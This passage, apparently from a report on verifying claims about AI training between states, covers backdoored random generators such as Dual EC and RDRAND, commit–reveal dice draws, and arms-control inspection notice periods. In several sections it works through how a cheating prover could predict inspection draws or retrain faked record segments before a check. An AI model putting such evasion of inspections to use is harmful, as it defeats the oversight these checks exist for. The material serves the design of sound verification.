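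Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own Q instead of the official one. It said the firewalls passed Dual EC's output through another generator, which would have hidden the blocks an attacker needs. But both generators shared a loop counter. Dual EC left the counter at its final value, so the other generator never ran. The same release lengthened the random numbers that the firewalls sent openly, from 20 bytes to 32, which exposed a complete block of Dual EC output.

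In 2012, someone broke into Juniper and replaced its Q, and Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years. Anyone who knew the d matching the new Q could decrypt traffic from the affected firewalls. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by buying a firewall, installing a Q of their own and decrypting its connections from recorded traffic.

Nobody has publicly confirmed who did it. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) names APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. China's foreign ministry objected to blaming China without conclusive evidence. A former intelligence official and three Juniper employees also told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some contracts.

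In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed the intrusion on a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and wrote that Dual EC neither caused nor aided it. Dual EC may have played no part in the break-in itself, but because Juniper's software already included it, the intruders only had to change a few constants to make the encrypted traffic readable.

Both risks apply to inspections. A verifier might use a generator that its rival designed, or the rival might break in and change a generator that the verifier had good reason to trust.

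### Predicting the next inspection

If the verifier uses Dual EC and the prover knows d, how much the prover can learn depends on how much raw output the verifier reveals.

The greatest danger comes from nonces, random numbers that computers use once and often send openly, and from any other raw output that the verifier publishes. In the joint draw where the prover reveals first, for example, the verifier reveals a 256-bit number last. If this number comes directly from Dual EC, it contains a whole output block plus two bytes of the next. The prover can recover the state in seconds and calculate the number the verifier will use in the next inspection. It can then try different numbers of its own until the combination gives a draw that misses every fake.

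A segment number reveals much less, just under 10 bits if it is one of 1,000. If the verifier's program uses a fresh output block for each segment, the prover has to guess the other 246 bits of the x-coordinate. Together, the 29 numbers carry about 289 bits, which may in principle be enough to identify the 256-bit state. But each number comes from a different block, and multiplying by d works only on a complete point. In their Juniper study, Checkoway and colleagues consider the attack infeasible with less than about 26 bytes of a single block.

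A program that wasted fewer random bits could be less safe. It might cut each 240-bit block into 24 ten-bit numbers and use them in turn. If the verifier announced the segments in the order drawn, the first 24 could reveal an entire block. The program would skip numbers that were out of range or already drawn, but each skip would multiply the prover's work by less than a thousand. Sorting the list before announcing it would protect the verifier far more, because the prover would have about 2^96 possible orders to consider for the first 24 numbers.

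| What the verifier reveals | Guesses the prover needs |
| --- | --- |
| A 32-byte random number | 2^16 |
| 28 bytes of one block | 2^32 |
| 26 bytes of one block | 2^48 |
| 29 segments in the order drawn, 24 to a block, none skipped | 2^16 |
| The same 29 segments in numerical order | About 2^112 |
| Segment numbers from separate blocks | About 2^246 |

Knowing the state lets the prover calculate later output but not earlier output, so it can predict the verifier's choices only from the next inspection onward. If the prover doesn't know how much output the verifier will use for other purposes before then, it can calculate a separate list of 29 segments for each possible starting point and place its fakes in segments that are on none of the lists. Ten lists cover about 255 of the 1,000 segments, and even 75 lists leave about 110 uncovered, which is enough for 100 fakes.

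The verifier can prevent this by hashing the generator's output before using or publishing it. Checkoway and colleagues suggest this after the Juniper case, along with separate generators for public and secret numbers. The verifier can also mix fresh randomness into the generator's state before each inspection. Fifty throws of an ordinary die supply about 129 bits, far too many for the prover to guess. Hardware generators can also supply fresh randomness, but they have their own faults.

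### Why testing the output doesn't help

Statistical tests check for patterns, such as too many ones or too few repeats. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed in March 2006 that Dual EC's output had a slight bias of this kind. But the bias does not reveal d, and removing it would not necessarily remove the back door.

For any given Q, the generator produces the same numbers whether or not anyone knows d, so no test of the output can reveal whether someone does. According to Checkoway and colleagues, tests can't detect a replaced Q either, because the altered Juniper firewalls produced output that looked as random as before. A year of monthly inspections would give the prover or an outside observer only 348 segment numbers to test, which might expose a badly loaded die but not a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG.

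Certification laboratories also use known-answer tests, which start a generator from a fixed seed and compare its output with the expected result. These tests show whether a program follows its specification, so a generator with a back door in its specification passes. Juniper's intruders also changed the expected answer to match their new Q. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) warns that neither kind of test guarantees unpredictable output. It adds that programmers can easily implement some other standard generators so that an insider can predict the output but it looks random to everyone else.

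The verifier therefore needs evidence about how the designer chose the constants. One way to provide it, described in Certicom's patent application, is to hash an arbitrary string and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. If P also has a verifiable origin, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer has no practical way to find d. An intruder could still replace Q later, as happened at Juniper, so the verifier would also have to check the software on its own machine before each inspection.

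## Hardware generators, and drawing lots without trusting one

Since 2012, Intel has sold processors with a built-in circuit that makes random numbers from electrical noise. Programs get these numbers with an instruction called RDRAND. A verifier could use the numbers to pick segments, or to refresh a software generator before each inspection, but it would have to trust the chip's manufacturer because it can't examine the noise.

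### How RDRAND works

Intel (2025) describes three stages:

1. A noise source produces a stream of raw bits.
2. A conditioning circuit uses AES, a standard cipher, to condense every 512 raw bits into 128.
3. An expansion circuit takes the condensed bits as a seed and encrypts a counter with AES. It produces at most 511 blocks of 128 bits before it takes a new seed.

RDRAND returns the expanded bits. A later instruction, RDSEED, mixes fresh noise into every number, and programs use it to seed their own generators.

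*Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012) explains the noise source in the first version. Two inverters, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, form a loop that can settle in either of two states. The circuit starts balanced between them, and random motion caused by heat tips it one way or the other, about three billion times a second. After each result the circuit shifts a little electrical charge to make the opposite result more likely, which keeps it near its balancing point.

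The raw bits are uneven. In data from early chips, the shares of ones and zeros typically differed by 12 percentage points, and on one chip by almost 25. They are still random enough for the conditioning circuit, which needs only about half a bit of unpredictability in each raw bit.

The chip also tests its own noise. It counts how often six patterns appear in each 256-bit sample of raw output and marks the sample as unhealthy if any count is out of range. The number of ones, for example, must lie between 110 and 164. About 1% of samples from a perfect source would fail. Hamburg and colleagues point out that these tests are meant to catch a source stuck on a simple pattern and can't measure how unpredictable the bits are.

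### Why outsiders can't audit the noise

Software on a finished chip can read only the generator's processed numbers. Intel left out the usual test connections, which could let an auditor read the circuit's internal state, because an attacker might use them to read it too.

Intel paid for the study by Hamburg and colleagues, who had no Ivy Bridge chips and so relied on data that Intel had collected from pre-production ones. They judged the design sound but found a fault that the chip's tests could miss. With an optional filter switched on, many samples passed even when the source was stuck at 1 for 96% of the time. Intel left the filter off in the first chips.

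Looking at the output doesn't help, because AES makes almost any input look random. Theodore Ts'o, who maintained the random-number code in Linux, wrote in the note to a change in that code that a dishonest chip could encrypt a counter with a key known to the NSA (Ts'o, in *random*). A dishonest beacon operator could use the same trick. Ts'o thought it unlikely that Intel had built its chip this way, but saw no way for the company to prove that it hadn't.

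Nobody has shown that RDRAND has a back door. The case against it is only that outsiders can't rule one out, while the evidence against Dual_EC_DRBG included leaked memos and a reported payment.

Intel has obtained US government certificates for the noise source in several families of processors. These may reassure an American company, but they come from a programme run by NIST, which also standardised Dual_EC_DRBG. Even allies use different standards. NIST's *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (2026) announces a report comparing the American and German rules, which differ in terminology, assumptions and requirements.

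### Mixing the chip's output with other sources

The reports about the NSA in September 2013 led to a petition against Linux's use of RDRAND. Linux keeps a pool of unpredictable data, such as the exact times of keystrokes and disk operations, and makes its random numbers from it. Torvalds (2013) replied in *Decision Maker Response* that RDRAND was only one of many inputs to the pool, so it improved the result even if the NSA had a back door in it.

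The developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, had been passing the output of hardware generators straight to programs. At a meeting that month they decided to feed it into a software generator called Yarrow instead. The FreeBSD Project's *EuroBSDcon 2013 Developer Summit Special Status Report* (2013) gives the reason: "we cannot trust them any more".

Critics replied that a malicious processor could cancel the other inputs. At the time, Linux combined its own result with RDRAND's output bit by bit, as two states do in commit–reveal. If Linux's result is 1011 and RDRAND also returns 1011, the combination is 0000. A processor that could read Linux's result could therefore make the combination any value it had been built to produce.

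In *'We cannot trust' Intel and Via's chip-based crypto, FreeBSD developers say* (ianG, 2013), a mailing-list contributor suggested doing this in microcode, the processor's internal software. John Kelsey objected that this sabotage would be far more complicated and specialised than weakening the generator, because the chip would have to recognise when Linux was about to combine the two values and find the right one.

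Ts'o shared that scepticism but changed the code anyway. In September, he proposed mixing in RDRAND earlier, so that a hash function would scramble any defect (Ts'o, 2013, a second note titled *random*). In December, he made RDRAND's output the starting value of the hash (Ts'o, 2013, a third note with that title). Donenfeld later changed the code, in *random*, to put RDSEED's output through a stronger hash together with the other inputs. To force a chosen result, the processor would then have to find, within the time of one instruction, an input that produces a given hash.

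Hashing stops a malicious chip from controlling the whole result, but the chip can still influence it. Bernstein's *Entropy Attacks!* (2014), on the cr.yp.to blog, considers a source that can see the other inputs before it supplies its own. The source can try different values until the hash has the bits an attacker wants, and forcing four bits takes about 16 tries. Arnold Reinhold, whom Kelsey (2014) quotes in *Entropy Attacks!*, called this control limited and suggested a deliberately slow hash to allow fewer tries.

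Four bits may not matter much in a 256-bit encryption key, but a cheating prover needs only about 22 tries to find a draw that misses its fakes. Two sources are therefore safer than one only if neither value can be chosen with knowledge of the other.

### A trojan that passed the built-in tests

In 2013, Georg Becker and three colleagues showed how someone could sabotage a generator like Intel's during manufacture. They worked from published descriptions of the design, not from one of Intel's chips.

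A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. Becker and colleagues permanently fixed individual memory cells at 0 or 1 by swapping one type of dopant for another in a few places. The wiring stays the same, so an optical microscope shows nothing unusual.

They applied this to the expansion stage, which holds a 128-bit key and a 128-bit counter. The trojan fixes the entire key and 96 bits of the counter. Only 32 bits can change, so each block of output has 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values instead of 2^128. Someone who knows the fixed bits can try every possible value. The output looks random to everyone else, and it passed NIST's statistical tests.

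The trojan also gets past the chip's self-test. When the chip starts up, it feeds a known sequence through the generator and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. Since the saboteur knows the sequence, they can simulate the test with different fixed bits until the checksum matches the stored value, which takes a few billion attempts. A manufacturer could prevent this by setting the test sequence with a secret key after the chip leaves the factory.

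In a spot check, the sabotaged generator would weaken the verifier's commitment. In the draw where the prover reveals first, the verifier starts by sending the hash of a secret number. If that number is a block from the sabotaged generator, the prover can hash all 4.3 billion candidates, find the one that matches, and then choose its own number so that the draw misses every fake. A 256-bit number needs two blocks, which raises the search to at most 2^64 candidates, a number a state could still search.

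In *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (Schneier on Security), Schneier adds that a saboteur could make the change very late, when the factory prepares the masks that pattern the chip. Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, therefore wants manufacturers to give users access to the raw noise. Metzger is less concerned about Intel's engineers than about having to trust every person in a long supply chain. Raw noise alone would not expose this trojan, though, because the trojan sits after the noise source. An auditor would also need to set the seed and check the chip's expansion of it against the auditor's own calculation.

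In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can be used to detect the sabotage, because it reveals the dopants. The examination destroys the chip, so a verifier could check only chips it doesn't intend to use.

### Failures that did happen

The known failures of random-number generators have mostly been mistakes, and each would have shown up in a different kind of audit.

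In 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code that fed randomness into the encryption library OpenSSL. After that, almost the only input that still varied was the number the system gives each running program, which had 32,768 possible values. Luciano Bello discovered the flaw in 2008, and every key made on the affected systems until then was unsafe. A statistical test of one long output would have missed the flaw. An auditor who restarted the program for each new key would have had an even chance of seeing a repeat after about 213 keys, though reading the changed lines would have been quicker.

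CrossTalk, a flaw that researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published in 2020, let a program on one core of some Intel processors read random numbers generated on another. The processors kept recent results of RDRAND and RDSEED in a buffer shared by all their cores. The leak did not alter the numbers, so no test of the output could have revealed it. An auditor would have had to test whether one program could read another's data. Once the flaw was public, an auditor only had to check the processor model and its microcode version. A verifier can also avoid such leaks by making its draw on a computer that runs nothing else.

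The 2025 fault in AMD's processors was visible in the output. When RDRAND fails, it returns zero and clears a flag to warn the program, as Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* explains. RDSEED uses the same signal. According to AMD (2025), the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED on its Zen 5 processors returned zero too often while reporting success. A seed made of such values could be mostly zeros, and a prover might guess it.

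Tom's Hardware's *AMD confirms security vulnerability on Zen 5-based CPUs* reports that a Meta engineer found the fault and could reproduce it by calling RDSEED constantly while another task used about 90% of the memory. An auditor would have needed to test the chip under a similar load and count the zeros, because a working generator returns a 32-bit zero only once in 4.3 billion calls. Until it released a fix, AMD advised programmers to use the 64-bit form of RDSEED or treat every zero as a failure.

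Eddie Tipton, who was in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, rigged the number-drawing software that the association supplied to many US lotteries. A hidden routine made the numbers predictable on three dates a year, if the draw fell on certain weekdays and late enough in the evening. Tipton and accomplices used it to win prizes in several states between 2005 and 2011.

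A test on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong. An auditor could have detected the problem by running the program with the clock set to every day of the year, or by comparing the installed program with one built from source code that others had reviewed. Tipton was exposed because an attempt to claim a $16.5 million jackpot anonymously led investigators to a security video of the ticket's purchase. They found the hidden code years later. The people who run an inspection draw could rig it in the same way, without having to claim a prize that might draw investigators' attention.

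### A source from each side

Two states are unlikely to let each other run all these tests on the machines that make their draws. They can avoid the need for them if each side brings its own source. With both delegations in one room, the draw could go like this:

1. Each delegation takes a number from its hardware generator and writes it down. It then throws an ordinary die 100 times in private, which supplies about 258 bits, and hashes the throws together with the hardware number to get a secret 256-bit number.
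2. The prover hands over its Merkle root.
3. The delegations exchange sealed envelopes at the same moment. Each contains a hash of the delegation's name and secret number.
4. They open the envelopes. The prover reveals its number first, then the verifier does, and each side checks the other's hash.
5. Both sides hash the two numbers together with the root. Each computes the 29 segments on its own computer, and they compare the lists.

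In step 1, the chip generates its number before the dice are thrown so that it can't adapt the number to the throws. Using both also protects a delegation if either its chip is predictable or its dice are loaded, as long as the other is sound.

Each state has to trust only its own source, because one random number is enough to make the combined result random. If China suspects that American chips have a back door, it can use a Chinese chip or rely on the dice alone.

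The sealed envelopes matter if the verifier's number comes from a weak generator, because the prover has already fixed its own number by the time it can search for the one behind the hash. The prover could still learn the draw before step 4 and refuse to reveal its number. The agreement therefore has to treat a refusal in the room as a failed check, and since the number is on paper, the prover could hardly blame a technical failure such as a power cut.

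### Drawing the segments with dice

The delegations can also do without computers and throw three ten-sided dice for each segment. Four ordinary dice work too. They have 1,296 possible results, and the delegations read them in a fixed order:

segment = 216(a − 1) + 36(b − 1) + 6(c − 1) + (d − 1)

If the dice show 3, 5, 1 and 6, the result is 432 + 144 + 0 + 5, or segment 581. The delegations throw again if the result is 1,000 or more, or if the segment has already come up. With ten-sided dice, the chance of at least one repeat in the first 29 throws is about one in three.

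| What the delegations need | Dice in each throw | Throws needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 of 1,000 segments | Three ten-sided | 29.4 on average |
| 29 of 1,000 segments | Four six-sided | 38 on average |
| 58 of 1,000 segments | Three ten-sided | 60 on average |
| 843 of 100,000 segments | Five ten-sided | 847 on average |
| A 256-bit challenge for a program | One ten-sided | 78 |

At half a minute per throw, drawing 29 segments takes about 15 minutes, but drawing 843 takes seven hours. For large samples, it is easier to throw the dice only for the challenge and use a published program to derive the sample from it, as in Colorado's election audits.

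Throwing dice only for the challenge also makes disputed throws less useful to the prover. Dice sometimes land at an angle or roll off the table, and if segments were drawn one at a time, the prover could use this as an excuse to reject a throw that picked a faked segment. The rules should still define an invalid throw in advance, and a neutral referee should decide whether each throw is valid before anyone reads the numbers.

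If each delegation throws its own dice under a cup, only one set needs to be fair. The dice are still worth checking, since both sets could be faulty. A fair ten-sided die has a 0.003% chance of showing no 4 in 100 throws, so 100 test throws would reveal a die that never lands on 4. The 29 throws in the draw are too few to reveal this, because a fair die has an almost 5% chance of showing no 4 in that many throws.

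People outside the room depend on witnesses and a written record. Each side could invite a witness from a neutral country and film the table with its own camera. A clerk from each delegation should write down every throw in order, including the invalid ones, alongside the Merkle root, the time and the selection rule. The delegations should compare lists after every throw and sign each page. Anyone can then repeat the arithmetic, although the record can't prove that the dice were fair.

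### Random choice in warhead verification

Researchers who study how to verify nuclear warheads use random choice for a similar purpose. An inspector wants to know whether an object is a real warhead, but its owner, called the host, won't reveal the design.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed sending neutrons through the object onto an array of detectors. A detector behind dense material counts fewer neutrons, so the raw counts would reveal the design. To hide the design, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring it to an agreed total. If the total is 5,000 and a real warhead would add 3,000 at some position, the host preloads 2,000 there. With a real warhead, every detector ends up near 5,000 and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

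A host with a fake warhead could preload the detectors to suit it. So the inspector also measures a reference warhead that it has reason to believe is genuine, for example because it came from a deployed missile that the inspector picked. The host prepares two arrays of detectors before the inspector decides at random which array goes with which object. If both arrays suit a real warhead, the fake gives uneven counts. If one array suits the fake, it has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, in which case both objects give uneven counts. After five rounds with newly prepared arrays, the host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

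The preloaded arrays correspond to the Merkle root, and the inspector's choice corresponds to the challenge. If the host knew the choice while preloading, it could tailor each array to the object it would be paired with and pass every time.

The instruments used to measure warheads raise the same problem as a hardware generator. The host may have rigged them, but it won't let the inspector take one apart after it has measured a warhead, because the instrument might contain secret data. One solution is for the host to supply several identical instruments. The inspector picks one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle.

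Suppose the host supplies ten instruments, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to dismantle. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector will find the evidence in the one it dismantles. The host does best to rig five, which gives it about a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged instrument and dismantles a sound one. If the inspector may dismantle four, the host's best chance of avoiding detection while a rigged instrument is used falls to 11%.

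The same method could protect the computers on which the verifier re-runs the segments, or a generator that the prover supplies. It works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged device after opening it. Recognising a trojan in the dopants requires an electron microscope and someone who knows what the chip should look like.

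## Notice periods for inspections in arms control

After the draw, the verifier's staff must travel to the site where they will re-run the segments, so the prover knows they are coming. Arms-control treaties have dealt with the same problem since the 1980s by setting a notice period, the time between announcing an inspection and the start of access, and by limiting what the inspected state can learn and do during it.

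### How much warning each treaty gives

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, set the pattern. Under the inspection rules in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, a short-notice inspection could go like this:

1. At 8 a.m. on Monday, the inspecting state announces that a team will land at midnight. It names the airport and the inspectors, but not the site.
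2. At 4 a.m. on Tuesday, the team leader names the site.
3. By 5 a.m., the host stops missiles, launchers and their support equipment from leaving that site.
4. By 1 p.m., the host brings the team there.
5. After a briefing of at most an hour, the inspection begins. It can last 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agree.

The host knows for 20 hours that inspectors will visit some site, but must close the gates within one hour of learning which site it is.

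START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, kept most of this timetable, as the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* shows. The CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, gave more warning. FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* sets it at 36 hours before the team arrives. In challenge inspections, inspectors search an area of their own choosing, which they name between one and 16 hours after arrival, according to FAS.

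| Regime | Minimum warning | When the host learns the site | What applies from then on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Treaty | 16 hours before landing | 4–24 hours after landing | Within an hour, missiles and launchers may not leave |
| START I | 16 hours before landing | Usually 4–24 hours after landing | Within an hour, the same ban, extended to containers that could hold a missile |
| New START | 32 hours before landing | After landing | Weapons covered by the treaty may not leave |
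| CFE Treaty, challenge inspection | 36 hours before arrival | 1–16 hours after arrival | Inspectors may search the area for up to 24 hours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival | At least 12 hours before arrival | The host records vehicles leaving, starting at most 12 hours after arrival |
| Routine nuclear safeguards | 24 hours for the most sensitive material, a week for the rest, none for some visits | In the notice | Seals and cameras already in place keep working |
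| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | In the notice | Inspectors may take swabs |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty (not in force) | 24 hours before arrival | In the request, up to six days before arrival | Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs nuclear safeguards to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. An agreement called the Additional Protocol gives the agency access to more places.

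New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. No negotiations on a new treaty are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, as Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes.

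### Why states accept notice

Some of the warning is travel time. INF inspectors had to file a flight plan six hours before leaving the last airfield outside the host's airspace, and the host had to approve it three hours before they left. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires each state to choose its points of entry so that inspectors can reach any inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours.

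Notice periods can be much shorter if states do some of the paperwork in advance. Under the INF Treaty, each side gave the other a list of up to 200 inspectors, and the host issued them visas valid for at least two years. The two sides also agreed on flight routes and clearance numbers beforehand. States that inspect each other's data centres could likewise approve staff and equipment long before any random draw.

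Escorts also need time to prepare. The host's officers meet the plane and stay with the team throughout its visit. They brief the inspectors on safety and provide protective clothing, because missile bases and chemical plants are dangerous.

The host also wants time to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. INF inspectors could bring cameras, but only the host could operate them. The host's escorts examined the inspectors' equipment at the airport, and both sides had to be present to open the store where it was kept. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. A company with other customers' data on its machines would probably ask for similar rights.

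For inspections of privately owned sites under the Additional Protocol, the US law reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the government to give the owner or operator written notice as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA.

### Hiding time and notice time

Advance notice is harmless if hiding or repairing a violation would take the inspected party longer than the notice period. The times below for missiles and factories are rough estimates, while those for the training record come from the example in which 1,000 segments take 100 days.

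| Evidence | Time needed to remove or repair it | Time available | Does the warning help a cheat? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile on a truck | Minutes to leave the site | One hour after the team names the site | Yes, unless someone is watching the roads |
| Nerve agent in a reactor | Hours to days | Up to five days | Yes |
| Breakdown products in soil or concrete | Possibly years | Up to five days | Much less |
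| Altered pipes in an enrichment plant | More than two hours | Two hours | Very little |
| Uranium particles on walls and floors | No reliable method | Two to 24 hours | Very little |
| Three faked segments, record not committed | About seven hours | 24 hours | Yes |
| 100 faked segments, record not committed | Ten days | 24 hours | A little |
| Faked segments in a committed record | Impractical | Any length | No |

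A host country can drive a mobile missile away before any foreign inspection team can arrive. Because the host knows where its illegal missiles are, it can move all of them as soon as it hears that a team is coming, without waiting to learn which site the team will pick. But the missiles then have to travel on open roads, where satellites may see them, and stay somewhere else until the inspectors leave. Inspections of declared sites will not find missiles that are already at an undeclared site, even if the inspectors give no notice.

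The five days in the table for a chemical plant are the 12 hours before the team arrives in the country plus the 108 hours within which the host must then let it into the site. That may be long enough to empty and rinse the reactors, but removing every trace is much harder. In 1992, investigators took soil from bomb craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village in Iraq that had been attacked four years earlier, and British chemists still found chemicals left by the nerve agent sarin.

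Some of these chemicals have innocent sources, such as flame retardants, so a trace can justify suspicion without proving that the plant made weapons. The host may also negotiate over where the inspectors take samples. Nobody knows how well the timetable would work against a state that was cheating, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. An enrichment plant releases tiny particles of whatever it produces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across. Workers can clean or repaint a room, but, as Iran discovered in 2003, they cannot be sure they have removed every particle.

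Uranium particles hardly decay, but some other evidence disappears on its own. An underground nuclear test can leak xenon-133, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 5.2 days. If inspectors under the test-ban treaty took the full six days to arrive, more than half of the gas would already have decayed.

If the prover has not committed to its training record, it can use the notice period to retrain any faked segments among the 29 drawn. There are usually about three, and each takes 2.4 hours to retrain on the original machines, so the prover could retrain up to ten in 24 hours. It would escape detection more than 99.9% of the time, as long as the verifier did not compare neighbouring segments.

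Once the prover has handed over a Merkle root that covers the whole record, any segment it retrains afterwards will not match the root, so a week's notice is as safe as an hour's. The prover can still delete files or refuse access, but it cannot replace a faked segment with a genuine one.

### Naming the site late

When inspectors name the site late, a cheat has to clean up every site instead of one. Suppose a prover with an uncommitted training record has 24 hours' notice of a check but doesn't know which segments will be checked. It can retrain ten of its 100 faked segments, and a draw of 29 segments then misses the remaining 90 fakes about 6% of the time. If it gets the segment numbers at the start of the 24 hours, it almost always escapes detection.

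The first announcement can still reveal something about the location. INF inspectors had to enter through the airport closest to the site, so when a team announced that it would land in Irkutsk rather than Moscow, the Soviet Union could rule out many of its bases. Challenge inspection teams under the CFE Treaty also have to announce a point of entry, which must be the suitable one nearest to or inside the area they want to inspect. A verifier that sends staff to one of several data centres could reveal part of its draw in the same way.

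Under the INF Treaty and START I, the inspection team leader could name the site before the announced time. But the deadline for closing the gates depended on the announced time, so naming the site early would only have given the host more time to move things.

START I had a second stage of late naming for missiles on trucks, which patrolled over large areas. Most regular inspections of these bases worked like this:

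1. The team leader named the base, and the host had 24 hours to bring the launchers back to their restricted areas, the fenced parts of the base where they were normally kept.
2. When the team arrived, the escorts told it how many missiles and launchers were there, marked them on a map and reported any launchers that had not returned.
3. The team leader then chose one restricted area to inspect.
4. The host kept that area closed until the inspectors reached it, and the other areas closed for six hours after the briefing.

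The host had to declare what was in every area before it knew which one the team would check, so a false declaration about any area was risky. Faking a segment of a training record is risky for the same reason when the prover commits to the record before the segments are drawn. The host could still move a launcher within an area, but it could not easily move one from an uninspected area to fill a gap in the inspected one.

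Late naming gives less protection when the host can count the visits. According to FAS, START I allowed a total of 15 regular and suspect-site inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility. After the second, the host knew that the facility would have no more of these inspections until the following year. Similarly, a prover that has seen the last of its 29 draws knows that no more are coming.

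The quotas also limit how much the inspectors can find. Under the CFE Treaty's long-term rules, each state had to accept inspections of up to 15% of its declared military units and depots each year. A state with 200 units and depots would receive at most 30 inspections a year. If ten of the 200 were breaking the limits and the inspectors chose 30 at random, they would miss all ten about 19% of the time.

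### Closing the gates

Naming the site late does little if the host can still empty it before the inspectors arrive. A movement ban works like a commitment the host makes an hour after the challenge instead of before it. An hour is long enough to drive a missile out of the gate. It is too short to retrain a 2.4-hour segment on the original machines, but a prover could swap in a previously prepared file within seconds.

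The INF Treaty barred missiles, their stages, launchers and support equipment from leaving the inspection site. START I also barred containers, closed vehicles and covered objects that were large enough to hide a missile or another item under inspection. An object counted as large enough if every dimension was at least 97% of that item's, so inspectors did not have to search every car.

The ban depended on the host's own guards until the inspectors arrived. The inspectors could then patrol the perimeter, stand at the exits and check vehicles before they left. They could also watch the exits of individual buildings large enough to hold a missile. New START kept a similar ban. An annex published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gave inspectors the right to read the serial numbers of undeployed missiles at the site when the restrictions began.

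START I also had a rule for bombers that were away from their base. If fewer than 70% of the bombers assigned to a base would be there during the first 20 hours of an inspection, the escorts had to tell the inspectors before they left the airport. The inspectors could then go ahead, choose another site, or go home without using up one of their inspections. The host therefore could not make them waste a visit by flying its bombers away, though it might still avoid an inspection of that base.

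The Chemical Weapons Convention has a weaker form of this control. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host has to start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over this monitoring when they reach the perimeter, which can be up to 36 hours after they land. They may search departing lorries but not people or private cars, so someone could carry out a small flask of nerve agent in a pocket, which is much easier to hide than an intermediate-range missile.

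### Watching the gate all year

Permanent monitoring removes the need for notice because the inspectors are already there. The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which was slightly larger. The Americans therefore had to make sure that no SS-20 left the factory inside an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). Up to 30 inspectors at a time could live beside the factory and monitor its gate.

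START I continued this kind of monitoring. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* required the escorts to satisfy the monitors that a departing vehicle did not contain a missile. The escorts chose the method, such as measuring the inside of the vehicle or its doors. If the door was too small for a missile, nobody had to look at the rest of the cargo.

The network taps proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would serve a similar purpose at a data centre by recording everything that crosses its boundary, without waiting for an inspection. Like the monitors at Votkinsk, they would have to cover every exit. They would be most useful against violations that leave no lasting evidence. A prover can stop undeclared training and wipe the chips' memory in minutes, so even two hours' notice of a visit would be too long.

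### Unannounced visits to enrichment plants

Most civilian enrichment plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate slightly lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. Operators connect thousands of them in groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, depending partly on how the pipes connect them. Inspectors want to see the pipes, but operators want to protect the centrifuge design, which could also help another country build a bomb.

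Between 1980 and 1983, countries with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors can ask to see the cascade hall without warning, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. That is long enough to cover sensitive parts, but too short to restore a cascade that has been rearranged to make weapons-grade uranium.

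The agreed number was four to 12 such visits a year for plants of moderate size. If each visit falls on a random day, four visits have a 29% chance of catching a violation that lasts 30 days, and 12 visits have a 64% chance. For a violation that lasts 90 days, 12 visits have a 97% chance. These figures hold only if the inspectors recognise the violation when they see it. An operator can enrich uranium further by feeding it through the same machines again without changing the pipes, so inspectors also take samples and weigh the containers.

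The frequency limit protects the operator from constant interruptions, and the random timing keeps the operator from knowing when it is safe to cheat. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows the same approach more widely, letting the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

### Mailbox declarations

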